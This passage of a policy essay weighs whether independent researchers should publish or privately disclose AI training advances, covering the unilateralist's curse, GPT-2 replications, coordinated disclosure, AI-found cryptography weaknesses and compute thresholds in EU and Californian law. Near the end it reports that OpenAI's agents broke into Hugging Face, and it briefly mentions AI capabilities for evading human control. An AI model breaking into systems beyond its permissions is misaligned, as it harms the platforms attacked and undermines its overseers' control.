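The condition about scale is a problem for independent researchers, because someone with eight rented chips cannot show that a method works in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A scale-dependent advance could therefore never qualify while only its inventor knew about it. Taken literally, the rule would let almost every hobbyist publish almost anything. Beren clearly doesn't intend that, and says that someone who has found a completely new way to train networks 100 times faster should generally not share it. Beren and Leake therefore agree on Razied's question,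 but they disagree about the much more common results that make training a few per cent cheaper.

An alignment researcher who replied to Beren also objected to the condition about scale. Suppose people had modern aircraft but no rockets. The first rockets would be much worse than the aircraft, and for years wouldn't fly at all, but working out how to make rocket fuel would still be important progress. The researcher thought the most hazardous AI work might be obscure theoretical neuroscience that produces no impressive programs. If Byrnes is right about a brain-like learning algorithm, an early piece of it would fail Beren's test in the same way.

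The same researcher pointed out that the danger depends on who is speaking. Unknown people announce the next great idea in AI all the time, and nobody listens, even when they are right. People do pay attention to a famous scientist giving a keynote, or to anyone who publishes code that sets a record. An independent researcher may therefore do little harm by describing a method in a blog post, but a lot by including working code.

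### The case for openness

The first reason to publish is that other people will find the mistakes. Readers of D𝜋's post corrected his claim to be state of the art. Publication also lets safety researchers outside the large laboratories study methods those laboratories may be using. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) adds that when laboratories publish their research, outsiders can see what they are working on and hold them to account.

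Credit is a less noble but powerful motive for publishing, though it doesn't show that researchers should publish. An independent researcher has no employer to vouch for their work, and publishing first may be the only way to get a job or a grant out of it. Withholding a result means giving up that chance, and doing so may achieve nothing if someone else publishes the same result six months later.

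Defenders of openness also worry about concentration of power. Giving the 10,000-fold method secretly to OpenAI would make one company far more powerful than its rivals, and would help only if the company used its lead to be careful, which Leake is sure it wouldn't do. Publishing gives everyone the same knowledge, but an advance that depends on scale would still mostly benefit the companies with the most chips. A method that made compute almost irrelevant would spread both power and the ability to do harm widely.

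In a 2017 paper on openness in AI development, Bostrom thought the short-term effects of more openness were mostly good, and that openness about safety techniques and developers' goals was probably good in the long run too. He was more worried about openness in science and source code, because it could leave the leading developers almost level when AI became very powerful. None of them could then adopt a safety measure that caused even a short delay without falling behind. On this view, an independent researcher has a stronger case for publishing a safety method than a faster training method.

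Paul Christiano, who helped start the evaluation team that became METR, argues in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) for sharing tests, test results and descriptions of what models can and can't do. He would also share small improvements to AI agents that are hard to separate from the results. He argues that developers and governments will take too few precautions if they underestimate AI. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing this information are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from speeding up AI.

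One reason he expects so little harm is that easy improvements run out. He guesses that bringing agent progress forward by one day now will slow it by about half a day later. He also thinks a day later is worth about twice as much as a day now, because researchers will have more dangerous systems to study and governments will be paying more attention. The half day gained later would then roughly make up for the day lost now. He considers any later slowdown from zero to 0.9 days plausible, and nobody has measured the effect.

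Christiano's argument suggests a compromise, although he was not defending the publication of powerful new training methods. A researcher could publish what a method achieves but not how it works, as Magic does. A public demonstration of the 10,000-fold method would warn governments that their assumptions about compute were out of date, but it would also show every laboratory that such a method exists and is worth looking for.

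### Attackers and defenders

People who find security flaws in software usually publish them after giving the maker time to fix them. Many researchers in the debate over AI have borrowed this practice and the arguments for it. Shevlane and Dafoe, then at Oxford University, ask whether those arguments hold for AI.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" compares how much a publication helps people misuse knowledge with how much it helps others stop them. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more. Attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, the maker can usually write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to everyone. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Publishing nuclear technology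 helps defenders even less, since the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often more like locks than software, because the weaknesses it can be used to exploit are hard to fix. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and almost impossible to change. Programs that detect fakes help only partly. The makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news for research, found that if they first removed the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

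Shevlane and Dafoe also ask who gains from a publication. Moderately skilled attackers benefit most, because less skilled ones can't use the discovery and more skilled ones could have made it themselves. But if only a handful of people in the world could have made the discovery, which they call the "Einstein case", even the most capable attackers benefit. Who benefits also depends on the form of publication. An explanation of the idea mostly helps strong researchers, code helps weaker ones, and a trained model helps people who can't afford to train their own.

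The comparison works well for a voice-cloning program but is much harder to apply to a faster way of training networks, which would help both cancer researchers and fraudsters and has no single victim to warn. Shevlane and Dafoe leave the general benefits of science out of their calculation and deal mainly with deliberate misuse. They say researchers must weigh the rest separately.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons like this, all of them publish. They would have each researcher ask what decision the whole field should make.

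### If twenty people know

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show how well-meaning people can release something harmful even when nearly all of them judge it correctly. Suppose that N people could each release a result, that releasing it would do more harm than good, and that each person mistakenly thinks the opposite with probability p. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one person releases it is

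1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If 20 people each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The result will probably get out even though each person is usually right, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. To reduce the overall risk to 5%, each person's chance of error would have to fall to about 1 in 400.

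Asking for a second opinion helps a lot, but how researchers ask matters. If each of the 20 chose one colleague in advance and published only if that colleague agreed, the chance of release would be at most 5%. If they kept asking until somebody agreed, it would be 26%. With a majority vote, it would be about 1 in 2 billion.

That last number is so small because the calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently. If all 20 had taken their opinion from the same respected blogger, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance would be 5% whether they voted or not. Real researchers are somewhere between these two extremes. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that everybody is trying to do good. Someone who wants credit, money or a job has another reason to publish, and if that raised each researcher's chance of a wrong decision to 10%, the 64% would become 88%.

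A vote is also difficult to arrange, since the 20 people may not know that the others exist and can't discuss the result without spreading it. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest that each person imagine the vote and follow its likely outcome, or publish only if the benefits seem to clearly outweigh the harms. In one version of their model, a person deciding alone should act whenever the estimated value is above zero. With four people, each should act only if it is at least one standard deviation above zero.

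One real example is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and a huge explosion, and decided to tell nobody. Other scientists could have made the same discovery, and some may also have decided to keep it secret. When war broke out, Rotblat feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

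*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, makes the opposing case. It cites Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, as people who acted without waiting for others to agree. It argues that people already have strong reasons to conform, such as loyalty to friends and fear of punishment, so another rule against acting alone might do more harm than good. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might not have improved history. But they suspect that people remember the unilateral acts that turned out well, and they point out that science now rewards originality much more than it did in Galileo's time.

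Commenters added that several of the heroes don't fit the model, because the curse arises among people who share the same goals, and these heroes disagreed with those around them about values. One proposed that people should form their own judgments but act together with others. That seems right for publishing, mainly because a researcher can still publish after waiting a month but can't undo publication. The exception is when waiting would itself do serious harm, for instance if the result reveals a danger that others need to know about.

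### How long a secret lasts

Silence is worth less if someone else is about to make the same discovery. Suppose that 20 groups could each rediscover a method, each at a rate of 5% a year. Together they have a rate of

20 × 0.05 = 1 a year,

so on average the secret lasts one year. The chance that it survives for t years is e^(−t), which is 37% after one year and 5% after three. Half of all such secrets would be gone in just over eight months.

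The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Average life of the secret |
|---|---|
| 20 groups, each at 5% a year | 1 year |
| The rate doubles every year, perhaps because AI agents do more of the research | 8 months |
| Half the groups that rediscover the method also keep quiet | about 2 years |
| The rate is equally likely to be 1% or 9% for every group | 2.8 years |
| Only 5 groups | 4 years |
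| Only 1 group | 20 years |

The row with the uncertain rate is the most relevant to real decisions, because nobody knows how hard their own idea is to find. The average rate in that row is still 5%, but the expected delay almost triples because a very hard idea might stay hidden for years. History has examples of both easy and hard ideas. Christiano says that several people independently discovered chain of thought (getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers) within two months of GPT-3's release. Several groups were also close to inventing the transistor. Claude Shannon's theory of information seems to have surprised nearly everybody, although people still disagree about how long it would have taken without him.

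Inventors are likely to overestimate how original their ideas are, as Beren found. If an idea is a small change to a standard network, many groups will probably try it soon, so hiding it achieves little. Secrecy could matter much more for an idea that works and that took an unusual combination of skills and six years to develop.

Both calculations assume 20 groups, and together they show why Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to think about the whole field. If one researcher keeps quiet and the others all publish what they find, the secret lasts about a year. Suppose instead that all 20 groups intend to keep quiet, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly publishing the method if it discovers it. The chance that the method becomes public within ten years is then only about a third. If every group eventually finds it, the chance rises to 64%, as before. But this also assumes that nobody uses the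 method, and a company could build a very powerful model with it while keeping it secret.

Delaying publication is only useful if somebody uses the time to prepare. If the discoverer tells nobody, governments and safety researchers won't know they have a year to do so. This is the best argument for telling a few people in private.

### GPT-2 and its copies

In 2019 several people faced a milder version of this decision. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February and published a paper about it, but at first released only a small version. It feared that people would use the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, to mass-produce fake news, comments and product reviews. OpenAI called its plan to release larger versions in stages an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security.

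Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, decided to replicate the largest version of GPT-2, though he had never used a Transformer. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google let him use its AI chips for free under a research programme. In June he announced that he would release the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

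He talked to OpenAI for an hour and didn't change his mind. Then he read the public responses, had longer conversations with another AI safety researcher, and decided to withhold the model. He wanted to show good faith. He thought someone would eventually copy a model that really was dangerous, and that researchers should be in the habit of cooperating by then.

Leahy gave up little by withholding his model, because tests had shown that it was weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had released. In *Addendum* he wrote that releasing it might still have some effect, since people could use it to build a better model, and that it would undermine his message. One LessWrong commenter suspected that giving up a model that didn't work was also a good way to save face. Leahy left two smaller models online, along with his code and instructions for collecting the training data, so anyone with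 enough computing power could have tried again.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, made the opposite choice that August. They had no experience with language models either. *OpenGPT-2* puts the value of the cloud computing for a training run at about $50,000, and Google again supplied the chips. They reported results similar to OpenAI's on most of the texts they tested, and released the model. They argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if the model was hard to copy, and that two beginners had been able to copy it. They also believed that large language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text, so defenders needed them. They had tried several times to contact the GPT-2 researchers with technical questions, without success.

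Two small teams tried to copy the model. Leahy withheld his copy, but the other team released a better one within about two months, as the calculation about 20 researchers would suggest. Delaying GPT-2's release may still have been useful, since OpenAI had wanted to try out a way of releasing models before the stakes were high, but it did not prevent a determined attacker with $50,000 from obtaining the model.

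GPT-2 did little harm. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later moved to Anthropic, looked back on the decision in an essay quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024). Clark thought that forecasts like OpenAI's tend to come true eventually, but that people are bad at predicting when the effects will come and how severe they will be, which is a serious problem if they base policy on those forecasts. The critics were right about GPT-2 but not about the danger in general, since much stronger models later made fake text cheap and common.

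Openness had benefits that were hard to predict in 2019. To train their copy of GPT-2, Gokaslan and Cohen built a public version of OpenAI's unreleased training text. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023.

The episode is only a partial guide to Razied's question. OpenAI had already shown that GPT-2 was possible and described how it worked, so the copyists only had to reproduce it. Someone with an unpublished training method can more easily keep it secret, because nobody else knows what to copy. Releasing the method could also do much more harm, since a single model soon becomes obsolete but people can keep using a better method to train new ones.

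The large laboratories now keep their best models and most of their training methods private, for commercial and safety reasons, while most independent researchers still publish. Leahy has taken both approaches. In July 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, which set out to copy GPT-3, according to his Wikipedia biography, *Connor Leahy*. He later helped found Conjecture, a company with written rules for keeping hazardous ideas secret, and he now warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction.

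## Whom can a researcher tell?

A researcher who decides not to publish may still want to warn someone privately, because keeping quiet gives nobody time to prepare. People who find security flaws in software have a routine for this. One of D𝜋's readers asked whether AI had a similar one and who would receive the report. The question puzzled D𝜋, who had already told everyone. The reader thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) should offer a form for people who believe they have advanced AI and fear ending the world with it, along with hotlines to OpenAI, DeepMind and the other big developers. Someone pointed out that MIRI didn't develop AI capabilities and would have to pass the idea on to people who did. One commenter guessed that an intermediary would still help, because outsiders could see that MIRI took the risks seriously.

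Another LessWrong user later asked what to do about a capabilities paper that "kinda spooks me". The user had found it in a discussion group and thought the group's members would happily use it to gain power. The method ran on individual computers. One person advised talking to a trusted confidant first and leaning strongly towards doing nothing. Another suggested posting it on LessWrong, where people who care about safety would see it. A third suggested emailing Anthropic, then working down a list of friendly alignment researchers until somebody showed they understood. A fourth said an organisation for this purpose was being set up. In the meantime, they recommended a form run by the effective altruism movement's community health team, marked for the attention of an "AGI risk landscape watch team".

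There seems to be no public record of what the watch team did, or whether it ever started. The person who asked the question later added that the paper had turned out to be minor, though they still thought the approach was promising. Someone else had an idea that might have been dangerous or worthless, told a friend who was closer to AI research, and then dropped it. Many such cases probably end that way.

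### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can reduce a danger before telling the public, usually with a deadline. For a flaw in a computer program, it has five steps:

1. **Report.** The finder writes privately to the program's maker, with enough detail for the maker to reproduce the flaw.
2. **Triage.** The maker's engineers check that the flaw is real and judge how urgent it is.
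3. **Fix.** They write a patch and test it.
4. **Deadline.** The finder has said from the start when they will publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days.
5. **Publication.** The maker releases the patch and the finder publishes the details, often after users have had a few weeks to install it.

The deadline matters because a company can otherwise ignore a report for years while its customers stay exposed. If the company doesn't reply, or if many companies' products share the flaw, the finder can go to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which contacts everyone affected. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) quotes a guide that describes the practice as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one.

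### Where the comparison breaks down

This routine could work for some discoveries about AI. If a researcher finds that a company's chatbot will help with something dangerous, the company can block the requests or withdraw the model. The maker of an open-weight model can't recall the copies, but it can at least avoid repeating the mistake.

A new training method works as its inventor intended, and no vendor can issue a patch that stops it working, so a disclosure deadline achieves much less than it does for a software flaw. In a LessWrong argument about recipes for pandemic viruses, one participant proposed telling the health authorities and publishing after about 90 days. Another said they would never publish, and asked what the authorities could do in that time when they had already been working on pandemic defence for decades. The same objection applies to a training method that would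 let thousands of people build a dangerous model, because the finder has no reason to publish after 90 days if no defence will be ready by then.

A software company that receives a report of a flaw has to pay for a repair, whereas a large laboratory that receives a better training method could save tens of millions of dollars on its next run. The laboratory could use the method without telling anyone and, if asked, say that its own staff had already thought of it, which might be true. Many companies also refuse to accept unsolicited ideas in confidence, to avoid disputes over who had them first.

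Sending the method to someone with no use for it would be safer, but that person may be unable to tell whether it works. Testing an advance that depends on scale takes far more compute than most universities or charities have. The organisations best able to test the method are therefore the ones that would profit most from it, which is a serious obstacle for every channel proposed so far.

Like a public demonstration, a private warning would show a government that its assumptions about compute were out of date, and it would let safety researchers test whether their techniques still worked on models trained in the new way. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that defenders get time to act only if dangerous people either don't know about a capability or can't get access to a system that has it. Anyone can rent chips, so people who know how a cheap training method works more or less have access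 to the capability, and defenders would have to rely almost entirely on keeping the method secret.

### Telling a small group

Conjecture, the company Connor Leahy helped found, has published its internal rules for keeping secret information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, such as code, techniques and theories for training networks faster. Staff must also hide that Conjecture is using, or is even interested in, a published technique for this purpose, because revealing this would draw attention to the technique.

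Each project is secret, private or public. A secret project has a written list of everyone who knows about it, and they may discuss it only with each other. People may share a private project with particular groups, such as another alignment organisation, but may not post about it. They may discuss a public project with anyone. Leahy, as coordinator, knows every secret. Any employee can ask him to make a new project secret, and he has to justify a refusal.

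Making a project more open is deliberately harder. A secret project can become private only if everyone on it and the coordinator agree. A project can become public only if everyone on it agrees and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approve. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it published the rules, and was considering Paul Christiano, among others.

Conjecture justifies the short lists with a simple calculation. If each person has probability q of keeping all the company's secrets, and they act independently, the chance that n people all do so is

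qⁿ.

With 30 people, the chance that the secret survives is 74% if q is 0.99, 21% if it is 0.95 and 4% if it is 0.90. The chance is better if a researcher consults only a few people. With q at 0.95, it is 86% if three people know the secret and 77% if five do.

The rules are meant to prevent accidents and would not stop a spy. Between organisations, they rely mostly on people's fear of losing their reputation, which Conjecture thinks is enough because alignment is a small field. Relying on reputation is less reassuring for an unknown researcher, who has none to lose in the field and may not know who has a good one.

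MIRI announced in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) that it would keep most of its results inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction yet to worries about dangerous AI research.

One reason was that MIRI found it hard to predict what an abstract result would lead to. It gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic, which tracks upper and lower bounds on the result of a calculation, makes the calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so a similar discovery about AI would be safe to share. But probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, although a programmer can now build an image classifier without thinking about it much. MIRI couldn't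 tell which of these its own results would resemble, and thought it might need a very long time to find out.

The other main reason was that researchers had been shying away from ideas that might turn out to be dangerous to publish. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. MIRI expected secrecy to reduce outside feedback and make it harder to hire and raise money. These problems would be worse for someone working alone, who has no colleagues to find mistakes.

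MIRI turned towards policy and public outreach in 2024, which should make it better at getting a warning to politicians, but it doesn't seem to have created the form that D𝜋's reader wanted. MIRI and Conjecture both designed their disclosure policies to control what information leaves an organisation, and neither policy gives an outsider an obvious way to make contact.

In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues looked at how biologists, nuclear scientists and security researchers handle dangerous information. They recommend that AI companies set up a review board of safety and security staff, complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before each release, and use private repositories that record the date of each finding.

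An individual researcher can't convene a board but can easily imitate the dated repository by writing up the method, computing a hash of the file and posting only the hash. A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the file. It reveals practically nothing about a long document, but anyone who sees the file later can recompute the hash and confirm that the file existed when the researcher posted it. This makes it less urgent to publish for credit, though it doesn't show that the method works, and other scientists may still credit whoever publishes first.

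The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and universities, issued broader guidance in 2021. It recommended that researchers describe possible harms in their papers, that managers review risks early in a project, and that conferences give risky papers a separate review. This is sensible advice for people who write papers and have managers, but a hobbyist who posts code to a repository will never go through any of these reviews.

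### A public clearing house

O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts in government, industry, academia and civil society, and proposed a plan closer to the routine for reporting software flaws. Finders would report dangerous capabilities they discover, a coordinator (preferably in the US government) would collect and sort the reports, and defenders would act on them. The defenders would include government agencies, AI companies, and firms such as those that make DNA to order.

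In one of their invented examples, a company discovers partway through a training run that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. It tells the coordinator, who alerts the government's cybersecurity agency. The company tightens security around the model, and the government then uses the model to find flaws so that operators can patch them. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks do little damage.

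The example works because the dangerous ability can also be used to protect people from the danger. That is common in cybersecurity but not elsewhere, and there is no obvious way to use a faster training method to protect people from its effects. The plan is also about what AI systems can do, such as helping to make weapons or evading human control. A method that makes every model cheaper to train doesn't clearly fall within the plan's definition, even if it would spread all of these abilities more widely.

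The proposed office would have 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. O'Brien and colleagues expected most of the early reports to come from five to ten large developers. They thought independent researchers might send more reports of lower quality, some of them important. To save time, they suggested giving trusted reporters an electronic signature that would mark their reports as high priority. Reports from a newcomer like D𝜋 would then be towards the back of the queue.

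Checking independent reports could be a lot of work for the office's staff. If they tested 1,000 claimed advances, about 50 false ones would pass at the rates assumed earlier, and the staff would need a second, more expensive test. For a method that depends on scale, that test might cost more than the office's whole budget.

The law could also discourage people from reporting. O'Brien and colleagues warn that confirming a dangerous ability can be a crime, for example if someone makes a controlled substance to test whether a model's recipe works. They want Congress to protect people who report, and AI companies to set up clear procedures for receiving reports from independent researchers.

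In 2024, researchers found no clear place in the US government to send voluntary reports on AI capabilities. Nothing prohibited such reports, but there was little guidance on how to make one. The Commerce Department did receive mandatory reports from companies under an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### Government offices in 2026

Three public bodies are the obvious candidates, but none is clearly the right place to send a new training method.

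The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) succeeded the AI Safety Institute, one of the offices O'Brien and colleagues considered for the role of coordinator. The Commerce Department made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. That suits a company with a model to test, but it is unclear whether CAISI would act on a report from an individual. The same is true of the UK AI Security Institute, which has strong technical staff but mostly works with developers.

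The EU AI Office has the most definite channel, an online tool for anonymous reports that it opened in November 2025. However, the tool is meant mainly for people with inside knowledge of a model's developer to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act, and inventing a faster way to train networks is not a breach.

Researchers can still write to any of these offices. They should probably describe the result, offer a demonstration, and hold back the method until they know who will read it and what that person may do with it.

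### The cryptography findings

The most important recent case of private disclosure in AI involves two companies with excellent access to government. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

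Anthropic had been much more open a few months earlier. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two other results at length: an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a weakened version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

The December findings did affect systems in use, but defenders could switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. It relies on different mathematics and doesn't share the weaknesses. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December three US government bodies disclosed that AI companies had made the discoveries and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". One of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged the operators of classified and military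 networks to switch to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch by several years, to the first half of 2027.

This is a form of coordinated disclosure, with a report, a fix and a partial announcement, but there is no public deadline for releasing the details, and the people who need to apply the fix don't know exactly what they are fixing. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) criticises the government for not naming the broken algorithms and for leaving independent cryptographers unable to explain the danger. As he understands it, the experts who know have promised to keep quiet.

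Other people started guessing what the secret was. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out that it might be an attack on a common type of elliptic-curve encryption. Whether or not he was right, his reasoning shows how hard it is to warn people without giving clues. Someone who announced Razied's 10,000-fold improvement would face the same problem.

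The recipient, the NSA, also had its own interests. It protects American communications and breaks other people's codes, so it could benefit from a weakness in common encryption. Soghoian asks whether it already knew. He also cites a Reuters report that the agency had shut down the companies' AI cryptography research and wanted a "first look" at future findings. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that the possible rules include security clearances for sensitive work and limits on what commercial users can do. The NSA has disputed such accounts, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Although the accounts conflict, a government may try to control what researchers do after they report a finding to it.

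| | Software flaw | Cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 | Faster training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | the program's maker | the US government | no obvious recipient |
| Who can check it | the maker's engineers | expert cryptographers | mostly large laboratories |
| Remedy | a patch | post-quantum cryptography | none |
| Usual deadline | often 90 days | none announced | none |
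| What the recipient might gain | a safer product | a way to read secret messages | cheaper and stronger models |

Anthropic and OpenAI had several advantages that an individual wouldn't have. Officials already knew them and had good reason to believe them. Each company's report was more credible because the other had also found weaknesses. They employed cryptographers who could check the results and lawyers who could negotiate with the government. They also controlled access to the unreleased models that had found the weaknesses. An independent researcher might have only an email address and a graph, and would be competing for attention with people whose chatbots had told them they had made a breakthrough.

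Such a researcher would probably do best to start with one person, chosen in advance, who understands the field, has no financial interest in the method and already knows people in government. If the result holds up when tested on that person's hardware, the two can approach an official together. The process would be slow and improvised, and someone as isolated as D𝜋 might not know the right person.

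## What do present laws ask of small developers?

The main AI safety laws apply to models and to the companies that train them. None of them requires anyone to report a new training method, however powerful, or names someone for a researcher to tell. Most people outside the large laboratories have no duties under these laws.

Legislators intended much of this. They wanted rules for the most capable models and needed a simple way to identify them, so most chose to use compute as the measure.

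### How a compute threshold works

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law imposes duties. A developer can estimate a model's training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens and compare it with the threshold. Developers choose both numbers, so they can do this before renting any chips, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists.

Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares people who don't have much. Vergnes paid about $0.66 for each 10¹⁸ FLOP and Magic about $2.50, which gives a rough price for crossing each threshold:

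| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it applies | Cost at Vergnes's price | Cost at Magic's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | the EU's basic duties | $66,000 | $250,000 |
| 10²⁵ | the EU's strictest duties; two Californian bills | $6.6 million | $25 million |
| 10²⁶ | laws in California and New York | $66 million | $250 million |

A run on thousands of chips seldom uses them as efficiently as a run on eight, so Vergnes's price is probably too low for the larger runs.

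A threshold's weakness is that it counts operations regardless of what they achieve. Suppose Chen's university group had Razied's hypothetical 10,000-fold method. A run of 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, the most the group used for Puro-2B, would then produce a model that would take 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP with ordinary methods. That is above the Californian threshold, but the run would still legally count as 1.7 × 10²² FLOP.

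### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed two levels of duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Its provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers who release a model openly and free of charge are exempt from most of the documentation but must still meet the other two requirements.

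The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can argue that its model does not pose this risk despite its size.

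The Commission can also decide that a smaller model poses systemic risk. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues (2025) recommended similar flexibility to Californian legislators. They noted that the Commission can consider a model's size, training data, cost, benchmark results and number of users, and that a panel of scientists can alert it to models that the numerical test misses. The EU can therefore deal with a small model that turns out to be dangerous, if someone notices it.

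The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university group that trains a model to study how training works is therefore outside the Act, and so is someone who publishes a method without a model. A hobbyist who posts a model for fun probably isn't a provider, because the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. But supplying a model for free can still be a commercial activity, so a start-up that does this to attract customers is covered.

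The boundary between research and commercial use can be unclear. Chen's group trained its models for research and then released them to everyone, including companies that might build products with them. This makes no practical difference now because the models were trained with less than 10²³ FLOP, but it could matter to a university with a grant large enough to exceed that threshold.

Many small developers modify a downloaded model instead of training one from scratch. Under the guidelines, they become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Covenant 72B, which volunteers trained over the internet, took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so someone modifying it would have to use more than 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to become a provider. That would cost roughly $100,000 to $400,000 at the two prices above. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute. A new provider's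 duties would usually cover only the modification, but a company that modified a systemic-risk model this heavily would take on the strictest duties.

The one-third rule does a good job of sparing hobbyists, but it measures the amount of further training rather than its effect. Even a small amount can remove a model's safeguards or give it a new skill.

### California and New York

California's first attempt to regulate the largest models was SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that regulating only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed, reproduces his reasons.

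A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires much less of companies than SB 1047 would have. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the same threshold as SB 1047 and defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

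| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic report on each new frontier model (release date, intended uses, contact details) | yes | yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | yes | yes |
| Protect staff who report serious dangers | yes | yes |
| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | no | yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | no | yes |
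| Fine of up to $1 million per violation | no | yes |

The last row is surprising because the law provides no fine for a start-up with little revenue that trains a model above the threshold and fails to report an incident. Few small companies could take advantage of this, since the training run alone would cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

A hobbyist who fine-tunes someone else's very large model doesn't seem to become a frontier developer. The definition depends on how much compute the hobbyist has used or intends to use, so the original developer's compute shouldn't count.

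The revenue test is meant to protect start-ups. Legislators first set it at $100 million, then raised it to $500 million as they narrowed the bill in response to its opponents. They also removed smaller models from the bill and took away the attorney general's power to change who was covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027.

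The legislature knew that it was leaving a gap. It wrote in the law's findings that the law should avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", and that those companies' models may in future pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

Even for models above the compute threshold, SB 53 requires companies to report only very serious incidents, most of which involve death, injury or enormous damage. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share models, but the attack caused none of these harms. An official in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The official was referring to the seriousness of the incident, not to compute. A similar attack by a small developer's agents would be outside the law both because the incident would not be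 serious enough and because the model would be below the compute threshold.

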